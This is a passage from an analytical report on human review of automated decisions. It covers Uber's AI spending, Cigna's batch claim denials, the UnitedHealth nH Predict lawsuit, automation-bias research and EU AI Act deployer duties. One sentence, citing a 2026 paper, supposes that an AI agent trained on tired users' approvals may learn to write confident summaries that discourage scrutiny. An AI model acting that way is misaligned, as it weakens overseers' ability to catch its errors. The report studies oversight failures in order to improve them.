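The overspending seems to have been small for a company of Uber's size. El Destape puts the average at $150 to $250 a month for each of about 5,000 engineers, which would be $9 million to $15 million a year. That is less than half a percent of the $3.4 billion Uber spent on research and development in 2025. If the averages are right, the cap affects only the heaviest users, some of whom spent up to $2,000 a month. If every engineer spent the full $1,500 a month on one tool, the bill would reach $90 million a year.

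Uber had difficulty partly because it could see the cost of AI more clearly than the benefit. Maruccia (2026) reports in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* that Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the company couldn't clearly connect its use of Claude Code with useful features for customers. AI agents made about 10 percent of the changes to Uber's code, but employees still reviewed their work, so Uber was paying for both the agents and the reviewers.

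The furniture company had the opposite problem, because its savings were easy to see and its losses were scattered. Company accounts may therefore favor AI that eliminates jobs over AI that helps people do them better, even when the second kind is worth more. An executive who has to justify a growing AI bill can point to job cuts much more easily than to better software. There is no evidence that Uber cut jobs for this reason.

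Uber kept using AI after the cap. In August 2026 Naga said the period of maximal AI spending, or "tokenmaxxing," was ending (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber’s tech chief says the AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending*). Later that month, *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reported that the company had reduced its AI costs while using AI more. Uber's choices to reward heavy use and later limit spending affected the outcome, but so did AI developers' prices. With a fixed fee per engineer, the same heavy use would not have exceeded the budget.

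## Human sign-off on automated claim denials at US health insurers

A company that pays for both AI and reviewers, as Uber did, can cut the cost of review without dismissing anyone by giving each reviewer less time per case. US health insurers provide some of the best-documented examples. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds, but the insurer employs the doctor and decides how quickly she works.

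### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The insurer Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, and one of its staff doctors signed the letter saying the test was not "medically necessary". The Cigna doctor denied about 60,000 claims in one month, according to internal records reported in 2023 by the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

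Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims through the same system, called PxDx, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for the two months. The average comes from company documents, and it may overstate the attention each claim received, because the doctors signed denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. Former employees said the doctors didn't see patients' records.

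PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", was a list of the tests and procedures Cigna would accept for each illness. A team under Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, wrote the list, and software flagged any claim whose codes didn't match it. The system did not learn from data or make predictions, so it was much simpler than the AI systems that companies adopt today. Cigna introduced it more than a decade before the investigation, and no AI developer helped decide how much human review remained.

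The list saved money because proper review was expensive. A denial that went through a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to do so. Staff expected the change to produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Cigna would have lost money if each of those denials had gone through full review.

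Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient went without care because of them. It declined to give further details. Ron Howrigon, a former executive, found the explanation about faster payment hard to believe because Cigna had already been paying these claims.

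Muney argued that PxDx identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that making doctors review each one would only add to the cost of medicine. A doctor who opens the file adds very little if the list is right, but the list can be wrong about a particular patient. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although it is hard to document a deficiency without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. We can't tell from one case how often this happened, and Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal.

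In the review condition, errors cost the firm money, but an insurer usually profits from a wrongful denial. If it wrongly denies a $350 claim, and one patient in twenty appeals and wins, it keeps about $332 on average, before the cost of handling appeals. (When an employer funds the plan and the insurer only administers it, the employer keeps the money.) An insurer that funds the plan itself pays both a careful reviewer's salary and the claims she stops it from wrongly denying. Unless it fears regulators, lawsuits or angry customers, it has a financial reason to keep a reviewer only if the law requires one, and then to pay for as little of her time as the law allows. At an assumed $150 an hour, 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time costs five cents.

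### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, concerns a prediction program called nH Predict. The company sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the government's health insurance for older people. These plans cover *post-acute care*, such as a stay in a nursing facility after leaving the hospital. In 2020 UnitedHealth paid over $1 billion for naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

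Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and no court has yet decided whether their allegations are true. They say nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing her with similar patients, and that UnitedHealth used the estimate in place of doctors' judgment. They also allege that employees had to follow the estimate or risk being fired, according to the summary in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). When a patient won an appeal, they say, UnitedHealth immediately issued another denial.

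The plaintiffs' best-known claim, which UnitedHealth disputes, is that more than 90 percent of denials are reversed on appeal. Even if that is true, the figure covers only the denials that patients appealed, so it doesn't show that 90 percent of all denials are wrong. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 50 patients appeal, and 45 of them win. Only 45 denials, or 4.5 percent, have turned out to be wrong. The other 950 were never appealed, and patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

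Separately, the health news outlet STAT reported, according to InsuranceNewsNet, that internal documents showed managers wanted clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm projected. If the algorithm projected 20 days, an employee who approved one extra day would exceed the projection by 5 percent. If the target applied to an average over many patients, she could lengthen one stay only by shortening others. Either way, the target would give her a strong reason not to disagree with the algorithm, even though she formally could.

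UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions, so the lawsuit rests on a "faulty premise". Its subsidiary Optum has also said that naviHealth is not generative AI, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. A program can influence a decision whether or not it is generative AI. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, again denies the central allegations, including the plaintiffs' description of how the program works.

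In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth had told customers in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care, so the plaintiffs can argue that it broke that promise if a program decided instead. Judges must treat the allegations as true at this stage, so he did not rule on what UnitedHealth actually did.

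The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, then required UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on the goals and use of nH Predict, the work of its internal AI review board, and how it evaluated and paid the employees who recommend care. UnitedHealth could withhold the source code. The court did not decide whether nH Predict determines coverage. It cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care had more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the allegations, but UnitedHealth may have changed other policies in those years, and the records should help show whether it did.

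The case is still some way from trial. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (May 2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert evidence for a class action, and by early September the court had not approved one. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth's use of the program made customers overpay for their insurance. On that theory, a customer could have lost money even if the denial of her claim was medically correct, because she paid for decisions by doctors and didn't get them.

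UnitedHealth has given the plaintiffs the names of the doctors who reviewed their claims, so the dispute is probably more about what those doctors did than about whether a doctor was involved.

### Whether reviewers catch a machine's errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make matters worse because an agency can justify using a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Green studied government, but an insurer that pointed to a doctor's signature to justify an automated denial would also be assuming that human oversight works.

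Experiments support much of his pessimism. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that alerted them to most events but missed a few. On the events it missed, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. The gauges showed both groups the same readings, so the students with the aid had evidently stopped watching them closely.

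Experts resist automation bias better than novices but are still vulnerable to it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
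|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is a rough measure of *d*, the share of the machine's errors that a reviewer catches. Even very experienced radiologists caught fewer than half. But the study compared good advice with bad advice and had no group that worked without advice, so the radiologists might have made some of these mistakes anyway. Other estimates of the effect of wrong advice are smaller. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled several medical experiments in *Automation Bias* and found that wrong advice from software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent.

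None of these people were insurance doctors, and the radiologists did look at the images. Doctors who never open the file cannot notice an error that shows only in the file, so *d* is zero for such errors, however skilled the doctors are.

Reviewers may also get worse with practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who approve a machine's work stop exercising the skills they need to judge it. The idea goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare emergencies in which they have to take over. The paper also describes a feedback loop. If developers train an AI agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

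Their paper takes a position on existing research and doesn't measure how much skill people lose. One estimate comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies performed without AI before and after the clinics adopted it. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of these patients before adoption and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads could explain part of the drop.

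### How weak review makes itself look useless

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term *fictional human oversight* for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but cannot in practice judge independently. The paper offers a framework for such failures but does not estimate how common they are. Kasneci and Kasneci also observe that a reviewer who approves nearly everything may be checking a very good model or may not really be checking at all. That uncertainty matters a great deal for companies deciding whether to keep reviewers.

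This can mislead a manager. The invented boiler-repair company has a 2 percent error rate and loses a total of $400 on each uncaught error. Suppose it cuts the reviewer's time from four minutes per booking to one, and she then catches 5 percent of the errors instead of half.

| Time per booking | Errors caught | Review saves everyone | Review costs | Corrections per 1,000 bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
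| 4 minutes | 50% | $4.00 | $2.00 | 10 |
| 1 minute | 5% | $0.40 | $0.50 | 1 |

At one minute per booking, review costs more than it saves, even counting the customers' losses. The reviewer corrects only one booking in a thousand, so the AI looks almost perfect to the manager. He can honestly report that review wastes money and propose to abolish it. But the AI is no better than before, and proper review would still save twice what it costs. The company treated the reviewer's ineffectiveness, which it had caused, as evidence that it didn't need her.

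The company can avoid this mistake by planting errors. If it adds 100 bookings with known mistakes to the queue and the reviewer catches five, her catch rate is about 5 percent. One correction per 1,000 bookings then implies about 20 errors per 1,000 (1 / 0.05). Kasneci and Kasneci recommend such tests, as do Mitchell and colleagues. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and a reviewer who recognizes the tests will appear to catch a larger share of errors than she normally does.

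Managers at the business-software company would have needed a test like this, or a careful second review of a sample, to tell whether their reviewers approved code without comment because the code was better or because they were overworked.

### When human review works

Reviewers sometimes catch a machine's errors under real working conditions. A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used software that scored how much risk a child faced, and for a time a technical fault made it show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The staff had their own information about each family to compare with the score.

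The order in which people see information can also help. In an experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by having them decide for themselves first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chooses software based on staff preferences may well choose a worse safeguard.

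A reviewer needs enough time to examine a case, enough information to reach a different conclusion, and the authority to act on that conclusion without being penalized. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar list by Sterz and colleagues, who add that an overseer must be in a fit state to work and motivated to do the job properly.

By former employees' accounts, Cigna's doctors had neither the time nor the information to scrutinize claims. The company also sent them a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they cleared PxDx cases. If the allegations against UnitedHealth are true, its employees had information about their patients but risked their jobs by acting on it. Both insurers could have changed these conditions without changing the software. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers drop productivity targets that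 discourage scrutiny and choose reviewers who don't benefit when the machine's output is approved. A doctor on an insurer's payroll may not meet that second standard, and in van Terheyden's case an outside reviewer finally got the test paid for.

Giving doctors more time per claim may not be enough to make their review effective. Faas and colleagues gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer, which is about twelve times Cigna's average. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn where the AI tended to go wrong and concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops were small and collected opinions, so they don't show that selective checking catches more errors. An insurer could test the idea by having doctors read fewer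 files more thoroughly.

The strongest objection to better review is its cost. Muney was right that reading every file would require many more doctors, and patients would eventually pay for them through higher premiums. Paying for a $350 test without review may be cheaper than carefully denying the claim, as Cigna had concluded before it had the list. The case for careful review is much stronger for a nursing-home stay, because the stay costs far more and a wrongful denial can do serious harm.

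### What counts as a human decision

The law was already stricter than Cigna's practice suggests. California required insurers to investigate claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who merely rubber-stamped software output would have difficulty complying with state law. But a former Cigna executive who helped conceive PxDx said that he and his colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers approved it. Newer laws are meant to be more specific about what the human has to do.

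California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to decide that care is not medically necessary. The professional must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law applies to any "algorithm, or other software tool" as well as AI, and to reviews after treatment, so it covers a simple list like PxDx. A doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening the files does not meet the law's requirements. But SB 1120 sets no minimum review time, so a doctor who opens each file for ten seconds would be harder to catch.

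The law also doesn't cover many patients. The federal provision that defeated most of the claims against UnitedHealth overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, and a different federal law shields many plans that employers fund themselves. Medicare's own rules require a physician or other appropriate professional to review a medical denial. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help make a prediction but must base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances.

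California's 2026 law on firing concerns dismissals that AI decides alone. The effect of any such rule depends largely on how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as AI's alone. If a manager's click were enough, an employer could comply as quickly as Cigna's doctors signed denials. An earlier California bill, SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, was meant to prevent this. If an employer relied mainly on software to dismiss someone, a human reviewer would have had to gather and examine other relevant information, such as personnel files, colleagues' assessments or witness interviews. Like SB 1120, the bill defined a human decision by the evidence a person has to consider.

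In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European data protection authorities have said that token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from this rule. The human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. The EU AI Act separately imposes oversight duties for high-risk systems.

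The Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 considerably in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a customer a loan, and she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. If only the bank's final step had counted, the customer could have lost her protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to.

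By this reasoning, if staff at a European insurer almost always followed a program's predicted length of stay, the prediction itself could count as the decision, even though a person gave the final approval. But staff who carefully review an accurate score will also agree with it most of the time, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether they exercised judgment. To show that its staff did, a lender would need other evidence, such as cases in which they rejected the score and their reasons.

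Even when Article 22 applies, an organization may automate a decision without prior human review if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can then demand human intervention and contest the result. This costs much less than reviewing every case, but it protects only people who object, and Cigna expected 95 percent of its patients not to object.

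## What the EU AI Act requires of organizations that use AI

Under the EU AI Act, an employer has duties to the people it uses software to evaluate, whether or not any of them object. The Act's heaviest rules cover *high-risk AI systems*, which include software for recruitment and credit scoring. Some of these rules apply to the company that sells the system and others to the organization that uses it. Most have not yet taken effect. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the rules on recruitment software will now apply from December 2, 2027.

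Suppose a supermarket chain buys a system that scores job applicants' CVs, so that its recruiters read only the most promising ones. The software vendor is the provider, and the chain is the deployer. In guidelines published in November 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, defined a deployer as whoever takes "responsibility over the decision to deploy the system" and over how to use it, even without technical control. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes this definition and gives the Commission's example that a company is not a deployer if it hires an advertising agency without deciding whether the agency uses AI. The guidelines concern transparency rules, but by the same reasoning, if the chain left recruitment to an agency and never asked how it sorted applicants, the deployer's duties might fall on the agency.

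### Why the CV-screening system is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. In National Law Review's *Podcast Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), the lawyer Éric Le Quellenec divides the employment uses into two groups. The first is recruitment, including targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The second is decisions about existing workers, such as promoting or dismissing them, monitoring their performance, or allocating tasks according to their behavior or personal traits.

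The Act's requirements apply only to software that counts as AI, meaning software that infers how to produce its results rather than only applying rules that somebody wrote. Le Quellenec gives a spreadsheet that filters candidates by years of experience as an example of software that isn't AI. A tool that learns from past hiring decisions to rank applicants is AI, so the Act covers the chain's system. Cigna's list of accepted tests probably would not have met the definition. An employer can therefore avoid the Act by using a crude enough rule, even if the rule treats applicants worse than a learned score would.

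The EU AI Act bans some recruitment software rather than classing it as high-risk. Since February 2025, it has prohibited employers from using AI to recognize emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Le Quellenec says this bans software that scores a candidate's enthusiasm from their face in a video interview, and that some of those tools are still on sale.

### What the vendor must build in

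Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that the system must enable the people in charge of it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
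- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it.

At the supermarket chain, a recruiter must therefore be able to open a rejected application, understand the score well enough to question it, and put the applicant back on the list. The vendor has some discretion, because it must provide these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

Overseers' awareness of automation bias may not protect applicants much, since even experts are prone to it. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure what share of the system's errors its overseers catch.

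The vendor must also supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and the human oversight it needs. An accuracy figure would help the chain estimate the error rate in the review condition, but an error is hard to define for CVs. If the vendor measures accuracy by how often the system picks the people past recruiters picked, the system can score well while repeating those recruiters' prejudices.

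### What the employer must do

Article 26 sets the deployer's own duties:

| Duty | What the supermarket chain has to do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Use the system as the vendor's instructions describe |
| Human oversight | Assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Input data | Make sure that any data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
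| Monitoring | Watch how the system performs, and suspend it and alert the vendor and the authorities if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Logs | Keep the system's automatic records for at least six months |
| Employees | Tell staff and their representatives before using the system on them |
| Applicants | Tell applicants that a high-risk AI system is helping to decide about them |

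Article 26 requires that reviewers have authority, and Article 14 should give them at least some of the information they need. Neither article mentions time for review, although a regulator could treat it as part of the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires.

Article 26 also lets deployers decide how to organize their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the vendor specified. Suppose the system rejects 9,000 of the 10,000 applicants. If a recruiter spends three minutes on each rejected CV, the review takes 450 hours a year and costs €18,000 at €40 an hour. If she reads only one in fifty, it takes nine hours and costs €360. Unless the instructions require more, the chain could argue that either arrangement complies. A regulator might disagree about the cheaper one, but the Act doesn't set a minimum amount of review.

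The vendor could settle this by requiring a recruiter to read every rejected application, because Article 26 would oblige the chain to follow the vendor's instructions. This gives vendors a new power over human review and slightly weakens the claim that deployers decide. But a vendor whose customers must pay for 450 hours of reading will probably lose sales to one that requires only nine hours, so vendors have a commercial reason to require as little review as they can defend.

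The duty to suspend a dangerous system may do more to preserve jobs. If the chain found that the software was rejecting almost every applicant over 50, it would have to stop using the software and have people read the CVs. It couldn't hire anyone if it had dismissed all its recruiters, so a cautious manager would keep some in reserve, although the Act doesn't require this.

The Act requires employers only to tell employees and their representatives that they will be subject to a high-risk AI system, and doesn't give them a say in the decision to use it. A German works council can demand much more. However, the Act lets member states adopt laws that protect workers better, and lets unions negotiate stronger protections in collective agreements.

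### Who must assess the effects on fundamental rights

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

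The supermarket chain is none of these, so it can skip the assessment. A city hospital that used the same software to screen nurses would have to describe how and how often it would use the system, whom this could harm and how, how people would oversee the system, and what the hospital would do if something went wrong. This division is hard to justify from an applicant's point of view, since losing a job because of a bad score harms a cashier as much as a nurse.

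*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method the Commission has given to EU-funded AI researchers. The researchers rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. If deployers used this method, a hospital couldn't offset a serious risk of discrimination with a low risk to privacy. The hospital would have to send its results to the national authority, but Article 27 doesn't require it to wait for approval before using the system.

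### When a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 transfers the vendor's duties to the chain in three situations:

1. The chain puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
3. It changes the purpose of another AI system in a way that makes the system high-risk.

The last of these could surprise many employers. If the chain tried to save money by having a general-purpose chatbot rank its applicants, it would apparently become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need technical documentation, a quality management system and a formal assessment of the system's compliance with the Act, all of which a supermarket would find hard to produce.

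The chatbot's developer would normally have to help by sharing documentation and explaining the system's known limitations. But it does not have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the developer's terms can therefore leave the employer with all of the duties and little of the information needed to meet them. The employer can still choose to use the chatbot this way, but complying will be much harder.

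### Fines

A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching the transparency rules is €15 million or 3 percent, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50*. Article 99 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, sets the same maximum for deployers that breach Article 26. If the supermarket chain had a turnover of €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million under the 3 percent limit.

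Small companies have lower limits. The amendment extended them to firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The maximum fine matters less than the chance of getting caught. The chain saves €17,640 a year by reading only one rejected CV in fifty. If a regulator considered this inadequate and the chain faced a 1 percent chance each year of a €1 million fine, the expected cost would be €10,000 a year, less than the saving. Reading them all would save the chain money only if the chance of that fine rose to nearly 2 percent. Rejected applicants don't see their scores or the recruiter's workload, so a regulator that relied on complaints would rarely learn of such a case.

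National authorities will do most of the enforcement against employers. Germany has given the main role to its Federal Network Agency, while the financial regulator BaFin will supervise AI in regulated financial services, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

### The timetable after the amendment

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. Without it, the high-risk rules for recruitment would have applied from August 2.

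| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and the AI literacy duty |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency rules for chatbots, deepfakes and some AI-generated text |
| December 2, 2026 | New bans on AI for making sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
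| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts |

A few rules therefore already bind every deployer. The supermarket chain can't analyze its employees' emotions, and it has to label any deepfakes it publishes. The invisible marking that the software adds isn't enough because, as Jones Walker notes, people can't perceive it. None of these rules requires a person to look at a rejected CV. Until December 2027, applicants depend on other laws for that, including data protection law's restriction on decisions based solely on automated processing.

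The amendment also weakened the duty on *AI literacy*, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way. Deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who worked with AI had "a sufficient level" of it. They now have to "take measures to support the development" of it, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The European Union justified the change partly by citing the burden on small companies. In November 2026, Legal 500's article on HR still said that employers had to ensure adequate literacy, which overstates the current duty.

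Under the old wording, a regulator could ask whether the chain's recruiters knew enough. Now the chain can probably comply by offering a reasonable course, even if some recruiters learn little from it. But the amendment didn't relax Article 26, which from December 2027 will require the recruiters who oversee the CV system to have actual competence and training.

Some employers may avoid the high-risk duties for much longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that if a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment clarifies that this applies to a whole type and model of system. If a vendor sells the first copy of a system in November 2027, it can sell identical copies in 2029, and neither the vendor nor its customers will have the high-risk duties.

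AI software changes often, so this exemption may not last long. Replacing the underlying model would plausibly be a significant change, while adjusting a screen layout would not, and there will be many disputes about updates in between. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid improving their products. Systems intended for public authorities get no permanent exemption. According to Orrick, their providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030.

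### Whether a nominal human role avoids the rules

A system for one of the listed uses isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. Under Article 6(3), it must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it looks for patterns in past decisions, and doesn't replace or influence a person's earlier assessment without proper human review;
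- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A vendor might claim that its CV scores only prepare for a recruiter's decision. If regulators accepted that claim, the chain could have a recruiter click "reject" on 9,000 applications, much as Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches, and neither the vendor nor the chain would have the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

That argument should fail for CV scores, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. *Profiling* means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as her likely performance at work, and a CV score does that. According to Legal 500, the Commission considers in its draft guidance how much the system actually influences employment decisions, so having a person formally make the final decision won't necessarily take a system off the high-risk list.

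A nominal human role may still help exempt tools that affect hiring less directly. Software that converts CVs to a standard format is probably exempt, and should be. A tool that summarizes each CV in three lines is harder to classify. If the summary leaves out an applicant's most relevant job, she can lose the interview just as she could with a low score. But the vendor can argue that the tool doesn't evaluate anyone and that a recruiter makes every decision.

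The vendor also makes the first judgment about whether its own product is high-risk. If it decides the product isn't, it has to document why and register the product in an EU database, but it doesn't need any authority's agreement before it starts selling. The amendment kept this registration requirement but reduced the information vendors must supply. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2, 2026, but lawyers were still working from the draft guidelines in November 2026.

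An employer can't safely rely on the exemption if it uses the tool in a way the vendor didn't intend. If the chain bought the summarizer and rejected people on the basis of the summaries alone, that could change the tool's purpose and make the chain the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. A regulator would have to find out how the recruiters used the summaries, which is much harder than reading the vendor's documents.

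### What the Act leaves to employers

The Act regulates how people oversee AI in the listed uses. Apart from its bans, it doesn't regulate whether an employer may automate a job or how many people the employer may dismiss afterwards. The supermarket chain could cut its recruiters from twenty to two and still comply fully.

The Act specifies a number of reviewers in one case. When a system identifies a person from biometric data, such as a face, Article 14 forbids the deployer to act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police and border authorities are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The Act has no similar rule for recruitment, such as requiring one person to read every rejected application, so employers choose the number of reviewers.

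Most of the AI that has changed jobs so far is not on the Act's high-risk list. A customer-service chatbot carries only transparency duties, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Klarna's assistant therefore has to make clear that it is an AI, but the Act doesn't require anyone to check its answers about late fees. The same rules would apply to a voice bot like Commonwealth Bank's in Europe. If Klarna used AI to decide who gets credit, however, that system would be high-risk.

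Coding agents aren't on the list either, so the business-software company could have let just as many changes skip human review under the Act, which wouldn't have protected its customers from unreviewed code. But if the company had used AI to evaluate its engineers' performance, that system would have been high-risk, and the Act would have protected the engineers from a bad evaluation.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the areas already listed, and only if the new use is at least as risky as the existing ones. It could probably add another kind of workplace software, but covering customer service in general would take new legislation because it isn't one of the listed areas.

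These gaps fit the claim that deployers decide what work AI takes over, because European lawmakers have left most of that decision to them. Lawmakers may still be able to influence it. Article 26 places duties directly on deployers, and comparing how many CVs employers read before and after December 2027 would test fairly well whether such duties change anything.

### Arguments about the delay

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it in July 2026. According to the amending regulation, the technical standards that would help vendors comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date could have raised costs significantly and without justification. Orrick also counts the standards among the main difficulties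 in implementing the Act.

This is a good argument for giving vendors more time, because a vendor that designed its oversight tools in early 2026 might have had to rebuild them once the standards appeared. The argument is weaker for deployers, because a supermarket chain doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software is scoring them or to put a competent recruiter in charge. Legislators could have postponed the vendor's duties and kept the original date for these two duties. Other deployer duties do depend on the vendor, since the chain can't follow instructions the vendor hasn't written or keep logs the system doesn't record.

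Applicants lose sixteen months of protection under the amending regulation, although it describes its changes as simplification without any loss of protection. An employer that recruits every autumn can run two more hiring cycles, in 2026 and 2027, without the duties. At 10,000 applications a year, the supermarket chain would process more than 13,000 in those sixteen months. Systems that reach the market during the delay can also benefit from the exemption for existing products, so some of the lost protection may never be restored.

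In November 2026, civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act. Uuk (2026) reported this in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI.

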